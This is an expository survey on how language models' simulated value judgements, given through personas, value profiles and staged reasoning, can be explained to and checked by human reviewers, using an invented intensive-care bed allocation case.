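# Explaining language models' simulated value judgements to human reviewers

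## What a simulated value judgement is and what it means to explain one

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. People ask these programs for facts and summaries, but also what would be fair, who is in the right, or which of two goods matters more. An answer to one of these latter questions is a value judgement, a verdict on what is good, right, acceptable or more important. Mayes, in *Analyzing Reasoning Containing Value Judgments*, gives a textbook definition of a value judgement as a claim about something's moral, practical or aesthetic worth. Philosophers still argue over how best to characterise such judgements, as Crisp noted in *Fact/value distinction* (1998), but a rough distinction is enough for sorting what a model writes. For example, "The older patient arrived at two o'clock" is a statement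 of fact, while "The older patient should have the bed" is a value judgement.

A simulated value judgement is any value judgement that a model produces, whether in the role of a person or group or as its own default answer. Calling it "simulated" leaves open whether the model has values of its own. A model usually gives reasons for its conclusion. The conclusion is the verdict, and the reasons it states in ordinary language are the rationale. Anyone who wants to use such a judgement will want a human to check it, and the rationale is often the only part of the process that person can read.

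### Whose judgement the model simulates

A model may simulate the value judgements of a named individual, a group, or no one in particular. In each case, a reviewer has something different to compare the result with.

When a model simulates a named individual's judgement, the reviewer can in principle ask that person. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes a system that adapts a model's advice to one user at a time, using that user's answers to a values questionnaire. The system is meant to express the user's priorities, which is a weaker demand than predicting what the user would decide.

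Surveys can show how opinions are spread across a group, but because the group has no single mind, one verdict with one rationale can at best be typical of its members. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that methods aimed at groups risk stereotyping because they treat the members as alike.

When the prompt names nobody, the model gives its default answer. *Values in the Wild* (2025), an analysis of hundreds of thousands of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, defines a value in this setting as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question. The definition refers to observable patterns in the answers and makes no claim about the model's internals. Those patterns may not reflect a single standpoint. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a warning by Haas and colleagues that a model can answer from several incompatible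 moral perspectives.

The usual way to make a model speak for someone is to give it a persona, a description of a person or role for it to answer as. A persona can be a single line or a long specification. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) wrote each persona for a simulated ethics debate as a structured file with a core principle, the character's typical questions, decision criteria and style of argument, and a list of "forbidden moves". Several of these personas each represent an ethical theory, so a reviewer can compare their output with that theory but not with anyone's actual opinion.

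### An invented example: the last intensive-care bed

Later sections return to the following invented case. A model receives the persona of a lay member of a hospital ethics committee, which advises on individual cases, develops policy and teaches ethics to staff. The persona is a retired teacher who cares about equal treatment and dislikes exceptions to rules. One intensive-care bed is free. A patient aged 71 arrived at two o'clock and a patient aged 38 arrived at four. Both will probably die without the bed, and the doctors give both the same chance of surviving with it.

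The model's verdict is that the bed goes to the patient who arrived first. Here are two rationales that it might give.

- **Fairness rationale:** Both patients have the same need and the same chance. Age does not weaken anyone's claim, and the order of arrival favours neither patient in advance, so it is a fair way to choose.
- **Clear-rule rationale:** Staff need a rule that they can apply at night without an argument, and families need one that they can check. The admission log settles who came first. Comparing ages would open every case to dispute.

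Either rationale would seem reasonable to a committee, but they commit the model to different responses when the facts change. Suppose it turns out that the younger patient arrived second because the ambulance went to the wrong address and lost three hours. A model that had relied on fairness should then become less sure of its verdict, or perhaps propose drawing lots. The clear-rule rationale gives no reason to change the verdict, because the recorded order of arrival is the same.

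The case reflects a real dispute. *Decision Model for Allocation of Intensive Care Unit Beds* lists "first come, first served", random selection and priority for the most seriously ill among the principles that people have proposed for emergencies. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* puts the use of these models for triage in its highest risk tier and would restrict it to governed research or pilot settings.

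### Value profiles and the Schwartz values

A value profile is a list of values with the weight that a person or persona gives to each, which makes it more precise than a description such as "cares about equal treatment". The list often comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defined values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's or group's life. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) adopts this definition and separates values from beliefs (what someone takes to be true) and from preferences (what someone picks over something else).

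*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) sets out ten basic values, which later work divides into 19. The table pairs each of the ten with part of an item from the current 20-item questionnaire, which Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) describe in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*.

| Value | Goal | Sample item: "It is important to this person…" |
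|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | to develop their own opinions |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | to have all sorts of new experiences |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | to enjoy life's pleasures |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | to be very successful |
| Power | Control over people and resources | to be wealthy |
| Security | Safety and stability | to be personally safe and secure |
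| Conformity | Restraint from breaking rules or upsetting others | never to violate rules or regulations |
| Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | to follow traditions |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close by | to help the people close to them |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | that everyone be treated justly |

The values form a circle. The same action can easily serve neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, while values on opposite sides, such as power and universalism, conflict. Two broad oppositions summarise the circle: self-enhancement (power, achievement) against concern for others (universalism, benevolence), and openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) against conservation (security, conformity, tradition). Hedonism sits between openness and self-enhancement.

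Respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to themselves on a six-point scale. GESIS, a German social-science institute, gives the scoring procedure for the older 21-item version. The analyst reverses the scale where necessary, so that 6 means "very much like me", and averages the items for each value. The analyst then centres these scores by subtracting the respondent's average over all the items. Suppose the invented committee member averages 6 on universalism, 5 on conformity and 2.5 on achievement, with an overall average of 4. The centred scores are +2, +1 and −1.5. Someone who also scores 6 on universalism but averages 5 overall gets only +1, because that person agrees with nearly everything. Centring matters because attitudes and behaviour depend more on how a person ranks competing values than on how strongly they endorse any one of them.

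A profile still has to meet a case. Poole and Jahanbakhsh, who use a 57-item questionnaire covering the 19 values, do this by multiplication. For each value *v*, a language model rates its relevance to the query, *r_v*, as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system computes

*s_v = u_v × r_v*,

where *u_v* is the user's centred score. The two values with the highest products go into the prompt. If universalism and conformity are both fully relevant to the bed, the committee member's products are 2 and 1, and they would probably be the two selected. But universalism fits the fairness rationale and conformity fits the clear-rule rationale. The profile narrows the field of reasons without telling anyone which of them did the work.

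The scores are also estimates. Schwartz and Cieciuch's *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* found that the 57-item questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups and two more in most. Schwartz's questionnaires don't specify a setting, and he accepts that a person's priorities in a particular situation may differ from their general ones. A retired teacher, for example, may weigh things differently when serving on a committee. The period respondents have in mind can matter too. In trials of the 20-item scale, Ukrainian refugees asked whether to answer as they were before the war or as they are today, so the survey team added the word "now" to the instructions.

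*Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used a 40-item version of the questionnaire on Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The resulting profile describes how a model answers the questionnaire. Separate evidence is needed to show whether it also describes how the model decides about beds.

### What an explanation has to do

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review of what philosophy and psychology have found about explanation, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Such questions are nearly always about why one thing happened *rather than* another, and whether an answer is good depends on that contrast. The fairness rationale properly explains why the bed went to the first arrival rather than to the younger patient. It doesn't explain why the committee did not draw lots, since a lottery also favours neither patient in advance. The clear-rule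 rationale explains that choice somewhat better, because families can easily check a log.

Miller also distinguishes explanation from justification. A justification gives reasons to think a decision is good, but it need not describe how anyone reached it. Much of the trouble with models' rationales is that the same paragraph can be an excellent justification for a decision and a false account of how the model reached it.

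The timing of an explanation gives a first clue to whether it influenced the verdict. A post-hoc explanation is written after the verdict, so it cannot have influenced it. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. It could have influenced the verdict, but the model may already have been heading for that verdict before writing the trace. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the steps in any given trace capture the model's internal decision process. A staged pipeline splits the judgement into fixed steps, such as listing the values at stake, weighing them and concluding, each with its own output.

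Four properties of explanations recur in the research, and they come apart more easily than their names suggest.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader. Faithfulness is how accurately it reports what produced the verdict. Faithfulness here does not mean being true to the persona, though some writers use the word for an output's match with its input. *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026) shows how an explanation could be plausible but unfaithful. The audit had a GPT-5 model choose between two patients for scarce services such as specialist appointments, and told it that need, prognosis and expected benefit were identical. Over 30,618 comparisons, the model chose the patient in the first position 76.6% of the time. The audit collected choices and scores, not reasons. If the model had added a rationale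 about fairness, many readers would have found it plausible, but it would have been unfaithful because it left out the effect of position. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences.

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related cases. An explanation can help with this without being faithful. Suppose the model always picks whichever patient is listed first in the prompt, and the hospital always lists patients by time of arrival. If the model's rationale says it picks the patient who arrived first, a reader will predict every verdict correctly, but for the wrong reason, until someone changes the order of the list.

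Contestability is the degree to which a reviewer can change the verdict by disputing a stated reason. Suppose a reviewer tells the model about the misdirected ambulance. The model concedes the point and replaces its plausible fairness rationale with the clear-rule one, which is also plausible, but the verdict stays the same.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to measure because nobody can observe the decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the existing tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

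### Reviewers, and why their task is hard

A reviewer is a human who checks a model's judgement. Domain experts, here an intensive-care doctor or a clinical ethicist, can spot a false medical premise or a missing consideration. The person represented can say "I would never have argued that", which no expert can say for them. Yun and colleagues, for instance, had 20 people review a model's account of their own values, inferred from their chats. Lay evaluators have neither the experts' training nor the represented person's knowledge of their own views, but they can judge whether the reasons are coherent and whether they find them convincing. Much of the evidence on explanations comes from lay evaluators, so it matters who took part in each experiment.

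Validating a judgement means establishing that it deserves acceptance. In the bed example, the reviewer would have to confirm the arrival times, decide whether the reasons support the verdict, consider whether this committee member would reason that way, and find out whether those reasons produced the verdict. Careful reading helps with the first three, but the last requires running the model again on altered cases or examining its internals. Challenging a judgement is narrower, because the reviewer needs to find only one reason that is wrong or carries too much weight. But the system must also allow the reviewer's objection to change the verdict.

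Factual answers are easier to review because a reviewer can check something like the arrival time against the log. Who ought to have the bed cannot be checked this way, and more clinical data would not settle it. *How to allocate intensive care resources during the COVID-19 pandemic* points out that severity scores and outcome predictions rest on biological measurements, which cannot resolve an ethical dilemma. Two competent reviewers may accept every fact and still disagree. A reviewer who agrees with the model may simply share the values it expressed, and disagreement does not by itself show that the model made an error.

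Matching verdicts are also weak evidence of matching reasons. Zohny ran two debates about how to allocate 32 ventilators among 58 patients, each between six personas played by OpenAI's o3 model, and swapped two of the personas between debates. Both panels favoured a weighted lottery with no withdrawal of ventilators already in use, but their arguments differed. Legal risk and public trust were more prominent after a legal adviser and a duty-based philosopher joined. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them for appropriate reasons. A model could perform well without being competent by imitating the surface of moral argument.

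Reviewers must therefore rely mainly on the reasons, and researchers disagree about how far they can. Some hold that a simulated person's reasons make a judgement reviewable, since a reviewer can ask whether such a person would think that way. Others hold that reasoning in stages makes it reviewable, since each stage produces something to inspect. Still others hold that stated reasons do not explain the judgement, and this view has prompted proposals to tie the verdict to reasons that a reviewer can check or change. These views differ on four questions: whether the stated reasons predict the model's judgements, whether they match the reasons of the people represented, whether reviewers can find the faults in them, and whether they persuade reviewers regardless of whether they are sound.

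## The view that a simulated person's reasons make a judgement reviewable

When a rationale about who should get the intensive-care bed isn't attributed to anyone, a reviewer can judge only whether its reasons are good, and reviewers who disagree about the bed will disagree about that too. When the rationale is attributed to a persona, they can also check whether the reasons fit that persona. For example, two reviewers with opposite views about the bed could agree on whether the retired teacher on the invented ethics committee would argue from the order of arrival. They could look at the teacher's earlier votes, compare the reasons with the teacher's value profile, or ask the simulated teacher.

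The best argument for explaining value judgements through personas is that a simulated person's reasons make a judgement reviewable. Part of a moral question becomes a question of fact about a person, which that person, a colleague, or someone who knows the group the persona stands for is competent to answer. Bad rationales also become easier to catch. A general appeal to fairness is hard to fault, but a rationale in which this teacher dwells on the younger patient's career would look wrong to anyone who knew how little weight the teacher gives to achievement. And because one persona can judge many cases, a reviewer can check whether its reasons are consistent from case to case.

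Defenders of the view can accept that showing the teacher would reason this way doesn't show that the reasoning is sound, or that it produced the model's verdict. But the view requires something accurate to compare the reasons with. The methods below differ mainly in what they provide for this comparison, from a few labels to a month of conversation.

### A persona, a justification and a score

The simplest method uses only a prompt. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B to speak entirely from the perspective of a person with a given age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The prompt described personality using the standard Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), with one trait set high or low and the rest neutral.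 The researchers drew 500 combinations of attributes at random from roughly 10,000 possible ones.

The personas judged 131 quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Human annotators had split evenly on every one. Each persona was instructed to act as an impartial observer, write a justification of about 250 words that reflected every aspect of its identity and values, and then give a score from 1 (the narrator is to blame) to 5 (the others are). Because the justification came first, it could at least have influenced the score.

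Most of the analysis concerns the scores. Ideology and personality shifted them most, while social class made no significant difference. Libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least and authoritarian-right personas blamed the narrator most. In the moral concerns behind their judgements, liberal personas favoured care and fairness, and conservative ones gave more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Psychologists describe real liberals and conservatives in the same way.

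But a stereotype would be just as recognisable. The text for high openness describes the model's views as liberal, and the text for low agreeableness opens with distrust, immorality and selfishness. When a prompt contains such lines and also requires every attribute to show, a justification that fits the persona is evidence of little more than the model following instructions. Liu and colleagues warn that their personas may amplify stereotypes. They had no demographic data on the annotators, so they could not compare, say, a Nigerian persona's judgements with those of Nigerians. They also did not ask people from the groups represented to review the justifications.

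The role the prompt assigns also affects the judgement. Across 100 of the personas, GPT-4o's average score was 2.72 as an outside observer, 3.30 as the narrator and 1.82 as the narrator's opponent. The retired teacher could likewise reason one way on the committee and another as the younger patient's parent, so a reviewer has to know which role the model was playing.

### Adding reasons to what a person has said

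Six labels describe thousands of people equally well. A richer persona includes things that one real person has said, and Joshi, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds*, also added reasons for them. Their method, PB&J (for "Psychology of Behavior and Judgments"), starts from a person's demographic details *D* and eight answers that the person gave to earlier survey questions. For each answer, or judgement, *j*, a language model writes a rationale

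*r* = LM(*j*, *Q*, *ψ*).

Here *Q* is the persona so far, meaning the details and the eight answers, and *ψ* is an instruction about the kind of reasons to give. It may ask for life experiences, Big Five traits, Schwartz values or "primal world beliefs", such as whether the world is a safe place. There is also a version with no such guidance. Each rationale then goes into the persona beside the answer it explains:

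*Q*′ = (*D*; every pair of *j* and *r*).

Finally, a model receives *Q*′ and a new question *x*, and predicts the person's answer, *ŷ* = LM(*x*, *Q*′).

The main test used 750 respondents to Pew Research Center surveys of the American public, with ten new questions for each. GPT-4 predicted 45.7% of the answers correctly from demographic details alone and 49.6% when it also had the eight earlier answers. Adding rationales raised this to 53.5–54.4%, depending on their type. Asking the model to reason about each new question before answering, with no rationales in the persona, did not improve accuracy (49.2%). The much smaller Mistral 7B gained about as much from the rationales, rising from 42.2% to 47.6% at best.

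The gain is real support for the persona view, because purely decorative reasons should not help predict a person's other answers. Its size is less certain than the headline comparison suggests. In that comparison, Joshi and colleagues had GPT-4 answer in the first person when it had rationales and in the third person when it did not, because each version did best that way. When both versions answered in the third person, the rationales raised accuracy only from 49.6% to 51.1%.

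The rationales explain only the eight answers that the person actually gave. The simulated judgement comes with no reasons, so a reviewer can inspect the material the model worked from but has to infer how it reached its prediction.

That material is partly fiction. The instruction for life experiences is to fill in details that the person might mention, such as a university. One respondent's record listed postgraduate education without a subject, and GPT-4 described her as an environmental scientist who hikes and camps. She would presumably notice the invented details, but a stranger would have no way to identify them and might find the description more convincing because of them.

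Joshi and colleagues say they cannot validate whether their generated rationales match anyone's actual reasoning. In a pilot, they asked 100 people to write their own reasons for nine answers, then used GPT-4 to predict 21 other answers. Accuracy was 39.4% without rationales, 46.7% with the best generated ones and 48.5% with the reasons people had written. The last two figures did not differ significantly in statistical terms. Generated reasons can predict answers nearly as well as real ones, so accurate prediction is weak evidence that a persona's reasons are the person's own. Checking whether the two sets of reasons agree requires a separate test.

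### The method applied to the intensive-care bed

Suppose the committee's minutes show that the retired teacher once opposed letting a donor's brother move up the surgical waiting list. PB&J would first ask a model for a brief, reasonable explanation that the teacher might give for this view, grounded in the ten Schwartz values. The model might write either of these:

- **Universalism:** Everyone on the list has the same claim to treatment, and a family's generosity doesn't change that.
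- **Conformity:** The hospital has a rule for the list, and staff should follow it whoever is asking.

The chosen rationale goes into the persona, along with rationales for the teacher's other recorded views. The model must then answer the new question of who should get the intensive-care bed, given that the younger patient's ambulance was delayed three hours because it went to the wrong address.

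The universalism rationale gives the persona a reason to count the lost hours, and the conformity rationale gives it a reason to go by the admission log. The teacher's vote on the waiting list is consistent with both rationales. So the answer about the bed could depend on a sentence the model made up about a different case.

The persona view is most attractive here because the check is so easy. Before the model judges anything, the teacher can say which of the two reasons was the real one. A colleague who was at the meeting might also remember. Without either of them, a reviewer would accept both rationales, and a list of ten values gives a model many ways to explain a judgement. In one example from the study, GPT-4 explained a man's view that workplace diversity is "somewhat important" by citing universalism, power and achievement together, although universalism sits opposite the other two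 in Schwartz's circle.

### Profiles by simulated sociologists

Eight answers leave most of a person's values to be guessed. *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) started from a person's responses to the whole World Values Survey, an international questionnaire on subjects from religion and migration to corruption and trust. It used 14 "expert agents", each of them the model Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to act as a particular specialist, such as a demographer, a sociologist of religion, a criminologist or an ethicist.

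Each agent receives the respondent's answers to the questions in its field, with the wording of the questions and answer options, and fills in a fixed form. The ethicist's form includes entries for the person's core moral principles, their tolerance of dishonesty and of personal choices such as divorce, and their views on violence and surveillance. The criminologist's form includes an entry for how the person trades security against freedom. The completed forms make up the profile used to prompt a model to speak as that person.

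Wang and colleagues built profiles for 480 respondents, 40 from each of 12 countries. When the simulated respondents filled in the same survey, 90.8% of their answers agreed with the originals. However, the model was given a summary of the answers it had to reproduce, and the scoring was lenient, counting any two answers between 1 and 4 on a ten-point scale as agreeing. The result therefore mostly shows that the summary loses little information. This still has some value for a reviewer, because a summary by topic is far easier to read than a few hundred separate answers.

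In a harder test, the model had to predict the answers in one field from a profile with that field removed. Accuracy fell to 57.4%, compared with 52.1% for an older method that turns each survey answer into a sentence and lists them. The advantage over the older method was 13.7 percentage points in Britain and 0.1 in Egypt. Picking a side at random on a four-point agreement question is right half the time. Accuracy was lowest where respondents varied most, as on economic values (46.3%), which is where knowing the individual ought to matter. The harder test is more relevant to the committee's problem because the teacher will not have answered a survey question about this particular bed.

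The study also examined the reasons that the personas gave. Eight simulated people, four native-born and four immigrants, debated for 40 rounds whether to accept newcomers into their community, joined by a moderator and one participant without a persona. Two language models and three human raters (a government office worker, a sociology student and someone from the IT industry) then scored how well each participant's arguments fitted the profile. The human raters gave an average of 90 out of 100, against 82 for the older method. They gave lower scores, 54 against 46, for whether the participants sounded like people of that age and class.

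One persona, a simulated immigrant to Japan, shows what the raters were responding to. Under the older method, it listed the kinds of people it would not want as neighbours, including immigrants. With the new profile, it spoke as a naturalised citizen born in Brazil who worried about public safety and would let people come for work as long as there were jobs. A reviewer could trace each of those points to a line in the profile, and from there to a survey answer.

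But the chain ends at the survey answer. The raters compared the arguments with a profile that a model had written, on a scale that gives top marks only to arguments that explicitly refer to that profile. The real immigrant to Japan had no chance to say whether the worry about jobs was their own or the sociologist's interpretation.

### Asking the people represented

Yun and colleagues applied the persona view in full in a small study of 20 people. In their procedure, the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT), a model infers a person's values, speaks for them and gives its reasons. The same person then reviews all three.

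The researchers recruited participants aged 20 to 29 from their personal and professional networks. The participants included medical students, historians, an engineer and a café worker, and reported 15 cultural identities. For about a month they texted a chatbot called Day, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4. They had to complete at least eight sessions of five minutes or more. Most did far more, and the average participant sent 159 messages over a little more than three hours. Day's instructions described a casual conversation with a good friend and did not mention values, so anything the chats revealed about participants' values came up in talk about work, food, games and family. The participants also answered the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire, and each wrote three questions they would use to vet a possible friend.

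The participants then saw the results for the first time in a long interview. It began with a map of the topics a model had extracted from their chats (2,207 across the group). Eighteen of the 20 agreed that the map was accurate, although several noted that it covered only what they had happened to talk about.

Each participant then read unlabelled answers from four personas to each of five questions: one about wealth, one about community and individual freedom, and three that the participant had written. One persona drew on the participant's chats and another on their questionnaire scores. A third had random values, and the fourth was a deliberate opposite. Participants rated every answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), and the researchers converted the mean rating into a percentage, (mean − 1) / 5 × 100.

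| Persona | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the chats | 76% | 79% | 77% | 77% |
| From the questionnaire | 77% | 70% | 72% | 73% |
| Random values | 51% | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Deliberate opposite | 37% | 42% | 25% | 35% |

The overall figure of 77% corresponds to a mean rating of about 4.8, not the share of answers that participants accepted. The large gap between the chat-based persona and its opposite shows that people can recognise a persona with the wrong values. The random persona is probably the fairer comparison. It scored 51%, and some participants explained that it was pleasant and general enough to suit anybody, so agreeable but generic text could score about 50%.

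The questionnaire persona's result is the more interesting one for reviewers. That persona was built from only 19 numbers, one for each value, yet it scored within four points of a persona built from a month of conversation. There were 20 raters and their scores varied widely, so the gap is too small to draw conclusions from. If a short value profile is enough to produce answers that people recognise as their own, a reviewer could check the persona's reasons against 19 numbers without reading anyone's private messages.

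Yun and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the ratings. "Like me" covers both an answer's content and its wording, and participants sometimes accepted the belief but rejected the wording. One participant gave top marks to both his own persona and its opposite because he saw no contradiction between them. A high rating shows that a person is willing to accept an answer as their own, but not that they would have given that answer instead of another.

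### What the reasoning logs revealed

In the last part of the interview, participants compared two charts of their values without knowing where either came from. One showed their questionnaire scores, and the other showed scores a model inferred by answering the questionnaire on their behalf. Fifteen of the 20 chose the chart from their own questionnaire as the better representation.

The labels and the reasoning appeared only after that choice. For each of the 57 items, the log listed the model's score, its stated confidence, a short answer in the participant's voice and an explanation that cited the chats. The scores matched the participant's own exactly in 30.1% of cases and came within one point in 63.6%. Two numbers picked at random from one to six fall within a point of each other 44% of the time, so the 63.6% is less impressive than it looks. Agreement beyond chance was moderate for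 humility and achievement, and close to zero for independence of thought and for concern with one's public image.

The logs let people see why a score was wrong, which a number alone could not have shown them. The model gave one participant the maximum score for wanting to avoid shame, with 95% confidence, because she had written "I literally exist as if I'm embarrassed to exist". She had scored herself at 3 and explained that she doesn't much care what other people think. A man who had rated himself as caring about wealth found that the model disagreed partly because he had once mentioned a cheap kebab. He laughed and called the link forced. No domain expert could have corrected the woman's score as she did, and an ordinary reader would probably have accepted her quotation as good evidence.

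Sometimes the model's reasons exposed a fault in the participant's own answers, which were the standard of comparison. One participant realised from the log that she had misread several items on the questionnaire. Another thought that she had kept to the middle of the scale out of a Korean habit and that the model's bolder answers were closer to the truth. This complicates the persona view, which treats the person's known values as fixed and tests the model's reasons against them. When the two conflict, either may be wrong, and a reviewer can't tell which from the log alone.

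A simulated person's reasons can also mislead a reviewer. A doctoral student had answered 5 to an item on whether it is important that one's country is secure and stable. The model answered 2 for him, with the explanation that he didn't really think about the subject. The subject had never come up in his chats, and the model had treated its absence as indifference. But the student read the explanation and agreed with it: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He was the person best placed to review the answer, yet he dropped a value he had reported when the only new evidence was a fluent explanation that wasn't based on anything he had said.

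Yun and colleagues treat this as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output over one's own judgement. For the same reason, they distinguish perceived alignment, which is how well people think a model represents their values, from actual alignment, which is how well it does. They measured only perceived alignment. Because a persuasive explanation could have swayed the participants, they ask readers to take the participants' comments as reports of experience rather than as confirmation that the model was right.

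That distinction affects how to read the study's most quotable result, that 13 of the 20 participants agreed at the end that AI systems can understand human values. They gave this opinion after reading explanations written in their own voice, but they had chosen between the charts, 15 to 5 against the model, before seeing the reasons for its scores. The two questions are different, so the contrast doesn't prove that the explanations persuaded people. Still, the favourable figure was collected when persuasion had had the most time to work. Yun and colleagues concede that their findings may overstate how readily people would accept such inferences without the rationales.

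They suggest keeping the explanations but making them harder to absorb passively. The system would ask for the person's own view first, show its uncertainty, quote the messages it relied on, and give reasons both for and against its conclusion. In the student's case, it would have had no messages to quote. The study did not test whether he would then have stood by his 5.

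## The view that reasoning in stages makes a judgement reviewable

It is hard for a reviewer to dispute one part of a rationale written as a single paragraph. Suppose a model explains who should get an intensive-care bed in four sentences covering need, age, fairness and order of arrival, and a reviewer thinks it chose the wrong patient. The mistake could be a wrong fact, an overlooked value, too much weight on one consideration, or a conclusion that doesn't follow. The reviewer can reject the whole paragraph or write a rival one, but neither would show which of these to correct.

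In a staged pipeline, a reviewer who dislikes the conclusion can check the facts, values and weights in turn to find the first step they would not have taken. Two reviewers who disagree can do the same, and may find that they differ only over a single weight. Reviewers can also divide the work, with a doctor checking the facts, a clinical ethicist checking the list of values and the retired teacher checking the weighing.

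This view holds only if a reviewer can check each step separately and the verdict actually depends on the steps. Research since 2020 has made much more progress on the first condition than on the second. The view doesn't depend on personas, though a persona can reason in stages like any other judge.

### From rules of thumb to staged verdicts

Early work supplied the parts that a judgement could be split into. For *SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to read one-sentence situations, many from Reddit and an advice column, and to write down the unspoken rules that apply to them. Each "rule of thumb" joins a judgement to an action, as in "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". For a situation in which the narrator punches a friend who stole from them, the rules include that injuring people is unacceptable, that people should not steal, and that it is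 OK to want revenge.

The collection holds 292,000 rules for 104,000 situations, and reflects the norms of English-speaking North America. Workers also labelled the rules by 12 attributes, such as whom the rule addresses, whether the action is legal and how many people would probably agree. A reviewer can therefore accept one rule and reject another, and see which are contested. But the scheme doesn't combine the rules into a verdict on the punch.

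Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, added that step. They had GPT-4 write 218,000 values, rights and duties for 31,000 situations and trained a much smaller model, Kaleido, on the result. Given an action, Kaleido generates 100 candidate considerations, drops the irrelevant and repetitive ones, and scores the rest for relevance and for direction, meaning whether they support or oppose the action. For telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, honesty opposes and the friend's well-being supports. A verdict on an action *a* is then a sum over the considerations *v*:

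*V*(*a*) = Σ *R*(*v*|*a*) × *V*(*v*|*a*),

where *R* is relevance and *V*(*v*|*a*) is direction. Anyone can see what each value contributed, and a user can set the weight of a value to zero.

The formula uses relevance as a weight, and relevance is its least reliable part. Kaleido learned to score it from whether GPT-4 had produced a given value for a given situation, which isn't the same as whether the value matters. When Sorensen and colleagues collected 18 human ratings for each of 700 considerations, Kaleido's relevance scores correlated only weakly with the share of people who called a consideration relevant (0.25 to 0.31, depending on the model's size). Its verdicts also varied in accuracy, matching human labels 77.9% of the time on one set of moral questions and 48.2% on another, where always giving the most common answer would have scored 46.7%.

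A model might also recognise a value without being able to explain it, or the reverse. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately in *ValueDCG*. For "know what", a model reads a short text and decides whether it expresses a given value. For "know why", the model receives the correct answer and must explain it, rewrite the text to express the opposite value, and rebut a rival reading. GPT-4o marks each of these three responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked its marks against those of ten university-educated annotators. The ValueDCG measure is the absolute difference between the "know what" and "know why" scores.

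In Meta's Llama 2 family, the average gap grew from 23.4 points for the smallest model to 26.0 for the largest. Zhang and colleagues warn that the two scales are not directly comparable, so the size of the gap means little by itself. The differences between values are more informative. The largest model's accuracy ranged from 14.3% for security, worse than guessing among the three options, to 94.4% for conformity. Its explanations scored between 64.8 and 80.0 out of 100 for every value, so someone who read only the explanations would have had little idea which values the model could recognise.

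*SOCIALGAZE* (Vijjini, Menon and colleagues, 2024) has the model work through stages before it gives a verdict. The model summarises the story, picks out the narrator's relevant actions and then those of the other people, and finally gives a decision with a short rationale. The test used 1,500 posts from the Reddit forum of personal quarrels also used in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*. Asked in one step, GPT-3.5 blamed the narrator in 50.8% of cases, compared with 15.9% for the forum. With the stages, it blamed the narrator in 24.0%. Its macro-F1, a score that counts success on blamed and blameless narrators equally, rose from 51.8 to 63.0.

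One narrator was vomiting blood into a bowl as he walked to hospital with two small children, and he refused to push an old man's wheelchair across the street. GPT-3.5 called him selfish when it judged him in one step. After first listing what everyone had done, it noted that his hands were full and found him not at fault.

Lay raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compared GPT-3.5's staged and single-step rationales for 100 posts. They preferred the staged rationale in 52.8% of comparisons and the single-step one in 34.2%, but saw no difference in clarity. The raters had already read the verdict for each post, and Vijjini and colleagues attribute the preference to the fact that the staged rationales matched the verdict more closely. The preference is therefore weak evidence that the stages made anything easier to check.

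### The intensive-care bed in four stages

Suppose the model has to judge the bed case in stages and has information about the misdirected ambulance. Its output might look like this.

| Stage | The model's output | Where an expert could object |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | There is one bed. The patient aged 71 arrived at two and the patient aged 38 at four, after a three-hour ambulance delay. Their need and their chance of survival are the same. | An intensive-care doctor may doubt that the chances are equal, or ask how long each patient would need the bed. |
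| Values at stake | Equal treatment; clear rules. | A clinical ethicist may want the years of life each patient stands to gain on the list, even if the committee then gives them no weight. |
| Weighing | Clear rules strongly favour the patient who arrived first. Equal treatment counts slightly against, because of the delay. | The ethicist may answer that without the error the younger patient would have arrived at one o'clock, ahead of the other, so "slightly" is wrong. |
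| Verdict | The bed goes to the patient who arrived first. | Someone who accepts everything above may still think that so close a case calls for a lottery. |

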